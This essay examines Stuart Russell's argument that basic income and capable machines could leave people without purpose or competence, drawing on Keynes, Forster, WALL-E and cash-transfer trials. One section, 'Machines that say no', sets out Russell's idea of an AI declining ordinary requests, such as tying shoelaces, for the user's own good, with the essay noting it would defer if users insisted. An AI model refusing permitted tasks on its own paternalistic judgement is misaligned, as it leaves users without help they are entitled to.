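# Stuart Russell's warning that basic income could leave humanity without purpose or competence

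## What has Russell said about basic income?

Stuart Russell is a British-born professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. He and Peter Norvig wrote the textbook that most students around the world use to learn artificial intelligence. His 2019 book for general readers, *Human Compatible*, is mainly about keeping control of very capable machines. Since it came out, he has also argued in public about what people will do once machines can do most of the work.

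Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no work requirement and no means test. Russell doubts that it would be enough, because he thinks an income alone would leave people without a role. He warns separately that people who hand the running of their civilisation to machines will lose the ability to run it, which he calls enfeeblement. Nearly all his remarks about basic income are about the missing role.

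Several heads of AI companies now propose UBI or something similar. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) collects their positions for the Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), a charity devoted to the idea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that if AI permanently drives down the demand for labour, a significant fraction of the workforce will probably need long-term income support. He named UBI as one mechanism, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. Elon Musk expects work to become optional in less than twenty years, perhaps in as few as ten, and predicts a "universal high income". Sam Altman of OpenAI once put $14m into testing basic income, according to City AM's *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse*. In May 2026 he told *The Atlantic* that he no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone can handle the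 change. He now prefers "universal basic compute", roughly a share of computing power for everyone, or public wealth funds that would give citizens a stake in what AI earns, so his proposal is hardly a basic income any more. These proposals all address who gets the money, whereas Russell warns that basic income could leave people without purpose or competence.

### The twin who works for nothing

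Economists have a standard reply to the fear that machines will take everyone's job, and Russell knows it well. When a machine does a job more cheaply, society as a whole gets richer, people spend the gain on other things, and the extra demand creates work for those whom the machine displaced. Labour moves out of the automated parts of the economy and into the rest. For a long time, Russell told the World Economic Forum (2022), economists thought they had a mathematical proof that technological unemployment was impossible. (The term is Keynes's, from 1930, for machines destroying jobs faster than anyone finds new uses for labour.)

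Russell answers with a thought experiment in which technology makes a twin of every person on Earth, and each twin is more cheerful, less hungover and willing to work for nothing. He thinks nobody would keep their job. The twins could also do any new jobs that the economist had in mind for the people they replaced, so there would be no "rest of the economy" for labour to move into.

Taken literally, the example does not quite push wages to zero. One twin each would only double the workforce, and the world's workforce has doubled before without leaving half of it idle. An employer who had hired every available twin might still hire the original at some wage. The conclusion also requires that companies can copy software as often as they like, so that they never run out of twins. A worker's wage would then fall towards the cost of running a copy, which may well be less than a person can live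 on.

He expects this to happen in stages. His example in the World Economic Forum interview is the half-automated warehouse, where robots fetch the shelves and a person picks out the item because picking is still too hard for a machine. By his count, three or four million people do that job, and a robot that could pick reliably would eliminate it, since the rest of the system is already in place. Self-driving taxis, at perhaps a quarter of the present fare, threaten the jobs of about 25 million drivers. Machine vision as a whole could affect 500 million jobs, and language understanding another 500 million. He gave these round figures in conversation without describing a method, and probably meant only the order of magnitude. He is scornful about retraining everyone as data scientists, since the world does not need 2.5 billion of them. It does need more people to look after the old, but somebody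 who has driven a truck for 25 years cannot easily move into that work.

In getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, an interview from when his book was new, Russell points out that the cost of a house or a pencil is all the money that goes to people along the way, from miners' wages to factory owners' profits, so removing people from every stage would remove almost all of the cost. He calls this the logical endpoint and expects it to take a long time. The resulting abundance would support a life of leisure, so his objection to that life is not that it would be unaffordable.

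### "An admission of failure"

On this subject, people most often associate Russell with the phrase that UBI is an admission of failure. He has used it for about six years, sometimes to give his own opinion and sometimes to describe other people's.

In *Human Compatible*, Russell attributes the warning about basic income to other people. In the chapter on misuses of AI, he writes that some see basic income as a version of paradise, while others see it as an admission of failure because it assumes that most people will have nothing of economic value to contribute. Russell thinks the truth lies somewhere in between and depends on human psychology, particularly on Keynes's distinction between people who strive and people who simply enjoy things.

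Russell's most direct statement of his own view came in an interview with getAbstract, when he was asked whether people would work less or just do different jobs. He replied that he disagreed with people who expect UBI to let everyone live at leisure. He called the idea "an admission of failure" that treats people as having "no useful function". He was rejecting the claim that everyone could live at leisure on a basic income, and he said nothing against the payments themselves. Anyone who receives a payment with no work requirement is free to go on working.

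In April 2020, as members of the World Economic Forum's council on AI, Russell and Charles-Edouard Bouée launched a project in which more than 150 economists, science-fiction writers and AI experts tried to describe a good economy where machines do most of what we now call work. Russell and Susskind (November 2021), in *6 positive AI visions for the future of work*, report that the participants split into two camps. One thought that people without jobs would explore, volunteer and improve themselves. Its members usually supported some form of UBI, but acknowledged that schools hardly prepare anybody for such a life. The other camp thought that traditional work might still be essential and saw UBI as an admission of failure.

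The article does not take a side on UBI. In one of its six scenarios, UBI covers basic needs while people find well-being in unpaid activities, but the article calls none of the six unambiguously achievable or desirable. Still, in reporting the view of the camp that disliked UBI, Russell was probably describing one he partly shares. The phrase was in his book before the workshops began, and the article explains it in much the same terms as the book does.

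Within weeks, Russell gave the Reith Lectures, the BBC's annual series. He was the first computer scientist to do so, according to *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021), an announcement from his own institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The BBC broadcast the third lecture, on AI and the economy, on 15 December. According to *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a short summary on a socialist website, Russell granted that automation makes things cheaper and so creates a "wealth effect". But he expected employment to fall in virtually all sectors because of general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can quickly learn any task people can do and do it as well or better.

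He illustrated the point with a paintbrush. In his print version, a brush one hair wide makes painting a house so slow that nobody hires painters. An ordinary brush lowers the price, and thousands of painters find work. With spray guns, and then robots, every house is soon painted and the number of painters falls again. On Russell's account, the economists are right about the early stage of automation but wrong to assume that further automation never reduces employment.

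In this session, he reportedly acknowledged that wealth percolates upwards and added, "I don't know any near-term solution other than redistribution." The exact wording may be unreliable, because it comes from a self-described quick and sketchy summary whose publisher obviously likes the sentiment. The summary does not mention basic income. The remark does fit what he and Susskind had written a month earlier, when they asked for the gains from automation to be "fairly distributed in society".

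Russell returned to UBI in December 2025 on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. The Black Country Radio listing of the two-hour episode shows a segment of about two minutes on the subject. According to Podcasts Distilled's summary of the conversation, *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), he described the payment as a way to distribute wealth when AI produces most goods and services, and repeated the old criticism that it concedes people have no economic role. The summary is weak evidence of his exact words, but it presents the payment's use and its defect together, which the earlier statements do not. BIEN (2026) later listed the interview, along with others with Geoffrey Hinton and Tristan Harris, as a discussion of UBI as a policy for softening mass unemployment, but the listing does not show that he endorsed it.

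In an interview with a German business newspaper eight weeks after the podcast, Russell talked about chief executives and did not bring up basic income. He argued that once one company has replaced its CEO with a machine that answers a thousand emails in three seconds, its competitors' shareholders will want to do the same. He thought a company with no human management, perhaps with nobody but shareholders, was technically feasible, and that a decisive question would then be who owns the industry.

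### Against the payment, or against stopping there?

These statements are much easier to read as opposition to treating UBI as a sufficient answer than as opposition to the payment itself. Russell doesn't argue in any of them that people who lose their jobs to machines should go without money. He has reportedly said that he sees no alternative to redistribution in the near term, and in the World Economic Forum interview he was sarcastic about economists at Davos who thought private unemployment insurance might be enough. He objects whenever somebody offers the payment as a description of how people will live.

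There are two reasons to be cautious about this reading. The first is that Russell has not endorsed UBI either, and redistribution can take many forms. Knight quotes the economist Robert Reich, who lists different ways to share the same gains: wealth taxes that pay for childcare, elder care and healthcare; a sovereign wealth fund that owns half of all AI shares; and a UBI. Reich's first option would suit Russell rather well, since it moves money and creates jobs of the kind he favours. The second reason for caution is that "an assertion that humans have no useful function" is an objection to the message UBI sends, and a person who believed it strongly could object to the payment itself. A supporter of UBI would answer that paying people doesn't imply they are useless, any more than supporting a grown child through university does.

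*Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), a paper published by the Brookings Institution, presents this distinction as a policy choice for governments. If the only problem is lost income, a UBI can replace it. But if work is also an important source of meaning that has no substitute, governments will have to protect jobs too, for example by guaranteeing everyone one. Russell is clearly worried about more than income. He wants many people to do jobs that hardly exist yet, or exist only in a poorly paid and amateurish form, and he does not propose to guarantee existing jobs.

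### Work that people do for each other

Russell guesses that most people will end up in interpersonal services such as childcare, teaching, therapy and companionship, where the value lies in one person helping another. The obstacle is that we are bad at this work. He asked getAbstract why a childminder gets $6 an hour and free use of the fridge when a mechanic gets $125 an hour. His answer is that we know how to fix cars and train people to do it, but we don't know how to raise children, so we don't pay much for the attempt.

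The numbers change from one telling to the next. In the McKinsey Global Institute's *How to ensure artificial intelligence benefits society*, a conversation with the institute's chairman James Manyika, the comparison is with an orthopaedic surgeon at $6,000 an hour, and elsewhere the babysitter gets $5 and the surgeon $5,000. The explanation stays the same. The surgeon has hundreds of years of medical research and ten years of training to draw on, and the babysitter has next to nothing. (One of Russell's own tried to teach him and his sister to smoke when they were seven and nine.)

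Lack of knowledge surely explains part of the gap, but it can hardly explain all of it. A garage's hourly rate also covers the building and equipment, and most parents cannot pay a childminder more than they earn themselves.

Parents can pay only so much, and Russell does not address in these interviews where the customers for tutors and life coaches would get their money. If machines produce nearly everything, most income will go to the machines' owners. Customers could earn money by selling services to each other and to the owners, or they could receive it through redistribution. An economy of interpersonal services may therefore need something like a basic income to support it, at least while it gets going.

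Russell thinks people would be good at this work because they share the same kind of body and life. He told the World Economic Forum that anyone who has hit a thumb with a hammer knows what it is like, and that anyone who has not can find out without a PhD in neuroscience. The same goes for losing a parent or coming bottom of the class. He thinks that turning this advantage into a profession requires "a completely different science base" that studies how to make another person's life better and how to educate a particular child with a particular personality. He contrasts this with the trillions spent on the science and engineering of the mobile phone.

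"It will take decades and we haven't started," Russell told getAbstract. When he spoke to the World Economic Forum, there seemed to be decades available, because he put the median expert forecast for general-purpose AI at around 2045 and thought the problem was harder than most people did. In the German interview of January 2026, he gave about a 25 per cent chance that the necessary breakthroughs would arrive before the investment bubble burst. If they do, the technology will be ready long before people are prepared for work such as childminding.

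### Could machines do this work too?

Manyika objected to Russell's view, saying that machines could mimic empathy and that some people would argue automated systems could show it better than humans do.

Russell's own writing gives the objection some force. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) lists teaching children to read among the things that general-purpose AI could do for anyone who wanted them, along with building bridges and cooking dinner for a hundred guests. He also opened the conversation with Manyika by praising AI tutors. Yet Russell and Susskind count tutoring among the services that people would supply. If a machine can learn any task a person can do, it is not obvious why comforting or teaching someone should be an exception.

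Russell gave Manyika two replies of unequal strength. One was that machines "don't know what it's like", and that knowing this affects how you respond. A poet can sense from a draft how a reader will feel, and a comedian can tell whether a joke is funny. This is a claim about how well machines perform, so it could prove false as machines improve. A system that has never felt grief might still learn, from enough examples, what helps the bereaved.

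His other reply would hold even if the imitation were perfect. He said that when someone helps him, he wants that person to actually care about him, not just appear to. A customer who feels this way is paying partly for the human being. How much work this protects depends on how many people share the preference and will pay extra for it, which probably varies by service. People may insist on a human for company but not for help passing an algebra exam.

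Russell has also suggested that we might want to reserve interpersonal relationships for humans. In January 2026 he raised the broader possibility of a rule that only people may hold certain jobs, and agreed with his interviewer that politicians would be the first to protect their own jobs. Such a rule would keep people employed even where machines did the work better. But if customers would be just as happy with a machine, the wage starts to resemble a basic income with duties attached, and the worker may realize this.

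## Why does he expect people to lose purpose and ability?

Someone in a protected job of that kind might still be good at it. Russell's other warning is that after a generation or two hardly anybody would be. He argues this in the last three pages of *Human Compatible*, and the steps are easy to separate:

1. A civilisation survives only if each new generation learns how to run it.
2. That learning has taken an enormous effort, about a trillion person-years so far.
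3. People made the effort because they had to.
4. Machines that can run civilisation by themselves remove the need.
5. People will therefore stop learning, unless their culture gives them some other reason to go on.

Russell points out that knowledge stored on paper can't be used until it reaches somebody's mind, so running a sewage works has always required people who understand it. A capable machine can both store the knowledge and act on it, which means that for the first time a sewage works could keep running when no human understood it. People would then have no practical reason to pass the knowledge on, and Russell thinks its loss would be very hard to reverse.

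Purpose and ability would disappear at different speeds. People lose their role as soon as nobody needs what they can do, but their skills disappear only when they retire without anyone having learned from them. Russell tends to treat the two as one loss. In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, a 2020 podcast interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he describes a future in which humanity "has lost purpose" and most people have very little autonomy, knowledge or learning. He counts this as a disaster alongside nuclear war and climate change. But either loss can happen without the other. A surgeon whose hospital has switched to robots still has the skill but no use for it. A manager who approves whatever the machine recommends may not understand the decisions at all, yet still has a role, a salary and perhaps a sense of purpose.

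### A trillion person-years

Russell does not explain how he reached the figure of a trillion person-years of learning and teaching, but he says that more than 100 billion people have lived, which works out to about ten years each. That would be low for anyone alive today, but it is probably about right for a species in which so many died as small children. Five years each would give half a trillion and twenty would give two trillion, so the order of magnitude is roughly right either way. He also told the World Economic Forum that the chain of teaching goes back tens of thousands of generations. At 25 years a generation, even 20,000 generations would span half a million years, which is longer than *Homo sapiens* has existed, so he was either including earlier humans or rounding up.

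The trillion person-years measure effort, though, and most of that effort was repetition. Parents taught children to talk and find food, and those children taught their own children the same things, so a broken chain would not destroy a trillion years' worth of separate discoveries. The difficulty of starting again would depend on whether any teachers were left. Eight billion people learning for ten years each is 80 billion person-years, or 8 per cent of the historical total, and humanity already makes roughly that effort every generation. If the machines still worked and would teach people, most of what was lost could in principle be recovered in a couple of decades. If the machines had broken down and nobody could follow the manuals, recovery would be far harder.

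Russell writes that the trillion years "would, in a real sense, be lost". This seems fair if he means that nobody would have the knowledge in their head. To argue that the loss would be permanent, he relies on his claim that people learn only because they must.

### Would people learn if they didn't have to?

Russell supports this claim with stories of children who grew up without human company. He told 80,000 Hours that infants who somehow survive being abandoned in the woods don't speak at all, let alone write poetry or try to learn more physics. He concludes that scientific curiosity isn't natural and that thousands of years of culture produced it.

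These stories are rather weak evidence. Few cases are well documented, and the children had usually suffered terrible neglect, so it is hard to tell what caused what. They also lacked parents, friends and language, whereas the children Russell worries about would have all of these and lack only the prospect of being needed. The stories do support the more modest point that nobody invents physics from scratch, so the habit of studying it has to come from other people.

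Russell thinks this habit depends on its usefulness. In his view, schools give grades and societies hand out accolades and Nobel prizes mostly because competent people were useful. He considers and rejects the explanation that we value learning because of the Enlightenment. When the habit is no longer useful, he says, "we might see it decay very rapidly" unless we take steps to prevent that.

The history of Latin suggests a slower decline. English schools kept teaching it to boys for centuries after it had stopped being the language of scholarship, partly because universities required it and partly because it marked a gentleman, but most schools eventually gave it up. Prestige can help keep a skill alive for a long time, but perhaps not indefinitely. Some people have also learned a great deal without any financial need to. Charles Darwin, for example, lived on family money and never had to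 take a paid job, but he is only one man, and plenty of his neighbours with similar incomes spent their time on sport.

Robin Pomeroy, who interviewed Russell for the World Economic Forum, told him he envied young people because they can now read Shakespeare, hear any symphony or learn the piano without leaving their chairs. Russell replied that they have never heard of Shakespeare or Mozart but can name every character in the video games. This is unfair to the young, but he has a point about access. It makes learning easier for those who already want to learn, and his argument is about whether people will want to.

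### The Machine stops, the cruise goes on

In interviews, Russell usually explains enfeeblement by recommending *The Machine Stops* (Forster, 1909), a short story about people who live underground, each alone in a small hexagonal room where buttons bring food, music, clothing and hot baths. The Machine that supplies all this also carries their video calls. The main character, Vashti, gives ten-minute lectures on the history of music and knows several thousand people, but rarely meets any of them in person. When a passenger on an airship drops a book, he feels the muscles of his arm and leaves the book on the floor.

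The founders of the Machine left full instructions when they died, but each of their successors mastered only a part. Forster writes that year by year people served it "with increased efficiency and decreased intelligence", until nobody in the world understood the whole. Then strange sighs spoil the music and the bath water starts to stink. People complain to a committee, which promises to forward the complaint, and after a while they get used to the smell. One day the beds fail to appear, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus needs mending. Finally the Machine stops and Vashti's city dies in the dark, though her son Kuno has seen people living on the surface who may carry on.

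The danger is that people depend on something they can no longer repair. Dependence on machines is only part of the cause. In Forster's account, the better a man knew his own duties, the less he understood his neighbour's. We already have this ordinary specialisation, and nobody today understands a whole modern economy. It survives because somebody understands each part and can usually be persuaded to fix it. Forster's people lost such specialists too, and his story would be a better guide to our future if he had explained how.

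Vashti also complicates Russell's use of the story. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody in it has any kind of useful job and that very little purposeful activity is left. Her society looks that way from outside, but Vashti herself is always busy, turns down a visit to her son because she cannot spare the time, and believes she is becoming more spiritual. She has kept some sense of purpose even though her society has lost almost all its competence, and she is still lecturing when the communication system breaks down.

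Russell treats *WALL-E*, Pixar's 2008 film, as a modern version of the same story. Humanity has left a rubbish-covered Earth for a luxury spaceship, where robots have done everything for seven centuries. The passengers ride around in hovering chairs with screens in front of their faces, and they have become so fat and weak that they struggle to stand. Unlike Forster's Machine, the ship works well, but living like babies would harm the adults aboard even if the ship never broke down.

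In the book, Russell says that we would become passengers on a cruise run by machines that "goes on forever", as in the film, but the cruise in the film ends. The captain gets curious about a bit of soil, spends the night asking the ship's computer about Earth, then struggles to his feet and switches off the autopilot. The passengers go home and learn to farm. The computer had kept the knowledge they needed, and the captain was still curious after 700 years in which people had no practical use for curiosity. A viewer could reasonably conclude that enfeeblement is reversible, which is the opposite of what Russell wants the film to illustrate.

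The captain stands up and Vashti's city dies because the writers chose those outcomes. A story can show that a chain of events makes sense, and it can draw attention to a danger that an abstract argument would leave vague, but it can't show how likely the events are or how fast they would happen. Russell admires Forster for foreseeing video calls, online lectures and something like the iPad, but Forster's accuracy about technology doesn't make him right about how people respond to it. In his story, hardly anyone travels once they can see each other on a screen, whereas in reality people have video calls and still fly in large numbers. In *Man is the Measure*, a study of the story, Jonsson reads it as one culture's anxious response to rapid industrialisation. On that reading, it is good evidence of what worried an English novelist in 1909, but evidence of how machines affect people has to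 come from observing real people.

### Striving and enjoying

Russell's main source on the loss of purpose is the economist John Maynard Keynes, who looked beyond the Depression in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). Keynes predicted that in a hundred years living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times higher and the struggle for subsistence would be more or less over. He thought this would deprive mankind of its traditional purpose, because evolution had fitted us, "with all our impulses and deepest instincts", to solve the economic problem. He wondered whether to expect a general nervous breakdown, and thought he could see the first cases among the wives of well-off men, who no longer had to cook and clean and could find nothing more amusing to do.

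Russell borrows Keynes's distinction between two kinds of people. The "purposive" man cares more about the remote results of what he does than about the thing itself. He does not love his cat, Keynes says, but his cat's kittens, and really only the kittens' kittens. The "delightful" people can enjoy things directly. Keynes preferred the delightful people. He thought that we had "been trained too long to strive and not to enjoy", that the purposive habit was useful while the world was poor, and that most of us could gradually drop it. In the meantime everyone would need a little work to be contented, so he suggested three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. His forecast of growth has proved fairly accurate, but the fifteen-hour week has not arrived.

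The BBC advertised Russell's third Reith Lecture, *AI in the economy* (2021), with the question of whether Keynes was right that we were born to "strive". Keynes says in one place that nature bred striving into us, but in another that we were trained to it. The difference matters because a society can change its training within a generation or two but can do little about its instincts.

Against Keynes, Russell suggests that striving may be intrinsic to being human, and that lasting fulfilment comes from having a purpose and trying to achieve it, usually against obstacles. He contrasts climbing Everest with being put on top by helicopter. He says the UBI proposal assumes that the great majority of people are of the "delightful" kind, and this possible need to strive is his clearest reason for doubting that assumption.

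Russell's Everest example illustrates the value of effort well, but it is an odd one to use against a life without jobs. Climbers strive at something economically useless, often at great expense, and don't seem put off by knowing that a machine could lift them most of the way. If people need to strive, a basic income would leave them free to do it, and they might do more of it than they can now. Russell would have to add that most people need their striving to be useful to somebody else, which is plausible but isn't supported by the Everest example.

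Keynes's essay contains a better argument for Russell's warning. Keynes wrote that the wealthy are our "advance guard" in the land of leisure, and that most of those with "an independent income but no associations or duties or ties" have failed disastrously at living there. An independent income with no duties attached is nearly a definition of UBI. But Keynes's only evidence was his own observation of rich people, and he was sure that the rest of us would manage better with practice.

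### Where basic income comes in

In *Human Compatible*, Russell introduces UBI as a way to make Keynes's future affordable. He notes that in many countries people who don't work face poverty, so a world with little work would need a different economic system. People who share Keynes's vision therefore usually want some form of UBI, funded by value-added taxes or taxes on income from capital. Russell does not mention UBI in the enfeeblement passage, which comes more than 130 pages later.

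A school-leaver deciding whether to train as an electrician has two reasons to do it. She needs to earn a living, and she would have the satisfaction of doing something other people need done. UBI weakens the first reason, because she could get by without the wage. Capable machines remove both, because if a robot can wire a house better and for less, nobody needs her to do it or will pay her for it. Even if she needed money desperately, she would then have no reason to learn wiring.

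Enfeeblement could easily happen without UBI. People might live on dividends, family support, charity or pay from government-created jobs, and as long as machines ran the power stations, nobody would need to know how to run them. It could also happen to people in full employment, such as a manager who signs whatever the machine produces. Abolishing UBI would make such people poorer or more anxious, but it wouldn't teach them anything.

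In a world without capable machines, UBI alone could hardly cause a whole civilisation to forget how it works. Some people would probably work less, and a few might never learn a trade. But houses would still need wiring, and if too few people trained as electricians, the pay would go up until more of them did. If people stopped working on a large enough scale, the tax revenue that paid for the UBI would shrink, and the payment would have to shrink with it. Some recipients might still feel useless, but that is a separate worry.

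UBI may indirectly encourage enfeeblement by making it comfortable. Russell compares workers displaced by AI to the horses that were turned into pet food when engines became cheaper than their upkeep, and says that humans in that position will be rather unhappy with their governments. People with a decent income are less likely to protest, and so perhaps less likely to insist on keeping some of the work for themselves. This is a guess about politics, and it would be a poor reason to leave them destitute. A basic income would also give people time to study if they wanted to.

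### Machines that say no

Russell's remedy follows from his general plan for safe AI, which is to build machines whose only aim is to satisfy human preferences. The machines would start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. Russell told 80,000 Hours that human beings "in the long run do not want to be enfeebled", so a machine that served their preferences properly would sometimes refuse to help. It might decline to tie your shoelaces, as a parent does when it is time for the child to learn.

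A parent has good reason to refuse to tie a child's shoelaces, because the child will one day have to manage alone, but we don't expect the machine to leave. Its refusal would be more like that of a personal trainer, whom people can sack. Russell himself doubts that we will be like children to the machines forever because, as he notes with relief, children cannot switch their parents off. We could switch the machines off, and he wants to keep it that way. One of the main attractions of his design is that a machine unsure of our preferences will generally let us turn it off and will defer when we take control, so it could refuse to tie our shoelaces only until we insisted.

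A machine that learns what people want from what they do might conclude that they want an easy life if they always take the easy option. Russell points out in *If We Succeed* that a chess player who blunders did not want to lose, so the machine has to allow for human error. Everyone agrees on the aim of chess, but it is much less clear whether someone who never learns to cook because dinner always arrives has made a mistake or simply prefers not to cook.

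The problem becomes harder still after a generation, because preferences change. The same essay raises the question of whether a machine should serve the person of 2022 or the person they will have become by 2035. Someone who grew up entirely dependent on machines might sincerely like living that way. A machine that followed that person's wishes would have no obvious reason to withhold help, unless it gave more weight to what earlier generations had wanted.

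Russell's own, simpler doubt is that people wouldn't choose machines like this, or wouldn't stick with them. In *If We Succeed*, he imagines humanity as "a race of lotus eaters", after the people in the *Odyssey* whose fruit made sailors forget about going home, growing feebler as machines take over running everything. The machines might agree that this was undesirable and offer to stand back. But "exertion is tiring", and we might, in our usual short-sighted way, design systems "just a little more helpful than they would otherwise wish to be". He calls this a very slippery slope. Commercial pressure would presumably make the problem worse, since if an assistant refuses tasks for its customers' own good, they will switch to one that does them.

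Russell therefore concludes that the solution is cultural, not technical. He describes a tragedy of the commons, in which each person does what is sensible for himself and everyone ends up worse off. For any individual, it may seem pointless to spend years learning to do what a machine can already do. If everyone reasons this way, humanity loses its autonomy. Not everyone has to resist, though. Only a small minority understand power stations even now, and a few million enthusiasts might be enough to preserve the knowledge in each field, provided that the machines let them practise on something real. Everyone else would then depend on the enthusiasts as well as the machines, so most people would still have lost the autonomy that Russell cares about.

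He calls for a movement that would teach people to value autonomy and ability over self-indulgence, and compares it to a modern, cultural version of the military ethos of ancient Sparta. He admits that this means "human preference engineering on a global scale" and that we might need superintelligent machines to help. The proposal is uncomfortable because he objects to social media algorithms for changing what people want. It would also have people rely on machines to become less reliant on them. He doesn't say who would run the movement or what would happen to people who preferred self-indulgence.

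In October 2026 Russell told *The Information* that perfectly aligning machines with human goals is unattainable, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). He now regrets having used the term "alignment" for the problem in 2014, and thinks it a mistake to treat alignment as a single procedure after which people can leave the system to work alone. He was talking about control of AI in general, but his view makes enfeeblement look more serious too. If he is right, writing "do not enfeeble us" into a machine's instructions won't be enough, and people will have to keep noticing and correcting the wrong kind of help. The introduction to the 80,000 Hours interview raises the difficulty that children who never expect to need a job may not grow up informed enough to work out what they want the machines to do.

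## Does income without work take away purpose?

People can be without work for different reasons. A woman may give up her job because she can afford to, lose a job she wanted to keep, or live in a world where machines do everything and nobody needs her labour. Russell is warning about the last case, which nobody has yet observed. Researchers who run cash trials study people who have become freer to stop working, and find that few do. Researchers who study unemployment observe people who lost their jobs against their will. The cash trials mostly count against the idea that an income without obligations takes away purpose, but the unemployment studies suggest that losing work often does.

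### What people did with the money

OpenResearch, an American non-profit that Altman helped to fund, organised a trial in which 1,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40, got $1,000 a month for three years. Another 2,000 got $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 per cent. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the larger payments reduced labour-market participation by 3.9 percentage points and cut recipients' working week by one to two hours. Their partners worked less too, by about the same amount. Younger people seem to have accounted for most of the change, since OpenResearch's *Key Findings* show no statistically significant effect on employment or hours among people over 30.

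The recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. Using surveys and phone diaries, the researchers could rule out even small increases in childcare, exercise, job-hunting and self-improvement. Recipients took more interest in starting a business, but hardly any more of them started one. They reported higher wellbeing in the first year, but it then fell back to the comparison group's level. These results should discourage the camp in Russell's workshops that expected people without jobs to explore, volunteer and improve themselves. The results also aren't evidence of lost purpose, because the recipients ended up about as content as the comparison group, with slightly more free time.

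A German trial came closer to measuring purpose. From 2021 a charity paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years, and researchers compared them with 1,580 people who received only small rewards for completing surveys. All were aged 21 to 40 and living alone when the trial began, and about 94 per cent had paid work. In *Basic income and labor supply*, Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) found no change in employment and a fall of about 1.3 hours in recipients' self-reported working week.

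In *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (2025), Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues asked the same people how meaningful their lives felt. The payments raised recipients' sense of purpose by a quarter of a standard deviation relative to the comparison group, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 to 60th from the bottom. About half of this gap arose because the comparison group's sense of purpose fell, and the result is only weakly significant without adjusting for where people started. Still, if unearned money made life less meaningful, we'd expect the opposite result. Recipients also spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends. According to a March 2026 update, the gain in purpose remained 18 months after the payments stopped.

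The numbers don't support Bohmann and colleagues' suggestion that the Germans gained so much more than the Americans because they stayed in their jobs. On that account, which would suit Russell, some Americans gave up their jobs and lost the structure and company that work provides. But even if each of the four Americans in a hundred who left the labour market had lost a full standard deviation of mental health, a severe decline, the average would have fallen by only 0.04, and the German gain was about 0.3. The German trial was also too small to rule out a fall in employment as large as the American one. The researchers' other explanations seem better to me. American recipients typically shared the money with a household of three, and Germany's health insurance and welfare system already covered many of the costs that might have used it up.

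In Finland's trial, the state paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month in 2017 and 2018, which they could keep if they found work. Bernhard and colleagues report that the payments had no effect on employment. Recipients said they were more satisfied with their lives than the comparison group, who received ordinary unemployment benefits, although most people contacted for the survey didn't answer. Because both groups started out unemployed, the trial suggests that people prefer money without conditions, but it can't show whether money makes up for not having a job.

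The longest trial is in Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly began paying every adult in 44 villages about $0.75 a day in 2018 and promised to continue for 12 years. J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic in Kenya* describes the full trial of 295 villages, including some paid for a shorter period and 100 paid nothing. *Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the pandemic* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2020) found modest reductions in hunger, sickness and depression. *Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) reported that people were working as much as before, but had moved from working for wages to working for themselves. They had started more businesses, and the village economies had grown.

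### Paid for a while, among people with jobs

None of these trials tests Russell's scenario. A 30-year-old who quit her job for a three-year payment would soon need another and have to explain the gap, so it makes sense for her to keep working. The payments were also modest. Few Americans could live on $1,000 a month, and €1,200 was close to the German poverty line. Kenya's trial lasts much longer and includes whole villages, but 75 cents a day is too little to live on without working.

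A basic income trial can give people money without work, but it can't remove the demand for their labour, which matters more. Even with a generous payment for life, recipients would live among people who work, and employers would still want them. Bigger and longer trials therefore wouldn't settle whether Russell is right. They can test whether money without obligations is itself bad for people, and so far it doesn't seem to be.

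### Marienthal

The most famous evidence supporting Russell comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill closed at the start of the Great Depression. By 1932, three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. The psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied how the villagers used their time. *Work and meaning in the age of AI* summarises their findings: villagers borrowed fewer library books, dropped out of political parties, stopped going to cultural events and grew more hostile to one another. Men without work walked more slowly in the street and stopped more often.

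Marienthal resembles Russell's scenario more closely than any cash trial does, because almost a whole community stopped working at once. But the villagers were also very poor, and Jahoda's team noticed that the families with the least money were in the lowest spirits. Poverty probably explains much of the despair, but it explains less convincingly why people with empty days gave up library books. The women had lost their mill wages too, but they still had households to run, and they drifted through the day less than the men did. This fits Russell's view rather well, since he cares more about whether anybody needs what you do than whether they pay you for it.

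Later researchers have tried to separate the effect of losing a job from the effect of losing its wages. They compare the life satisfaction of people with and without jobs who have similar incomes, or follow the same people before and after they lose their jobs. Daniel Susskind, the economist who wrote up the World Economic Forum workshops with Russell, reports in the same paper that the fall in wellbeing is still substantial after allowing for income, which suggests that jobs provide more than money.

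Some of that fall may have other causes. Unhappy or unwell people are more likely to lose their jobs, and Susskind warns that researchers in this field often read too much into simple correlations. But *Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) cites a survey of research that links job loss to worse mental and physical health, withdrawal from social life and family disruption. The children of people who lose their jobs also tend to do worse at school.

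### Unemployed or retired

Korinek and Juelfs point out that retirement makes people happier on average, which suggests that having no job is not harmful in itself. Retired people can tell themselves that they have earned a rest, and customs and institutions support them. The economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found in German survey data that people who had been unemployed for a long time became more satisfied with their lives when they officially retired and were no longer expected to have a job.

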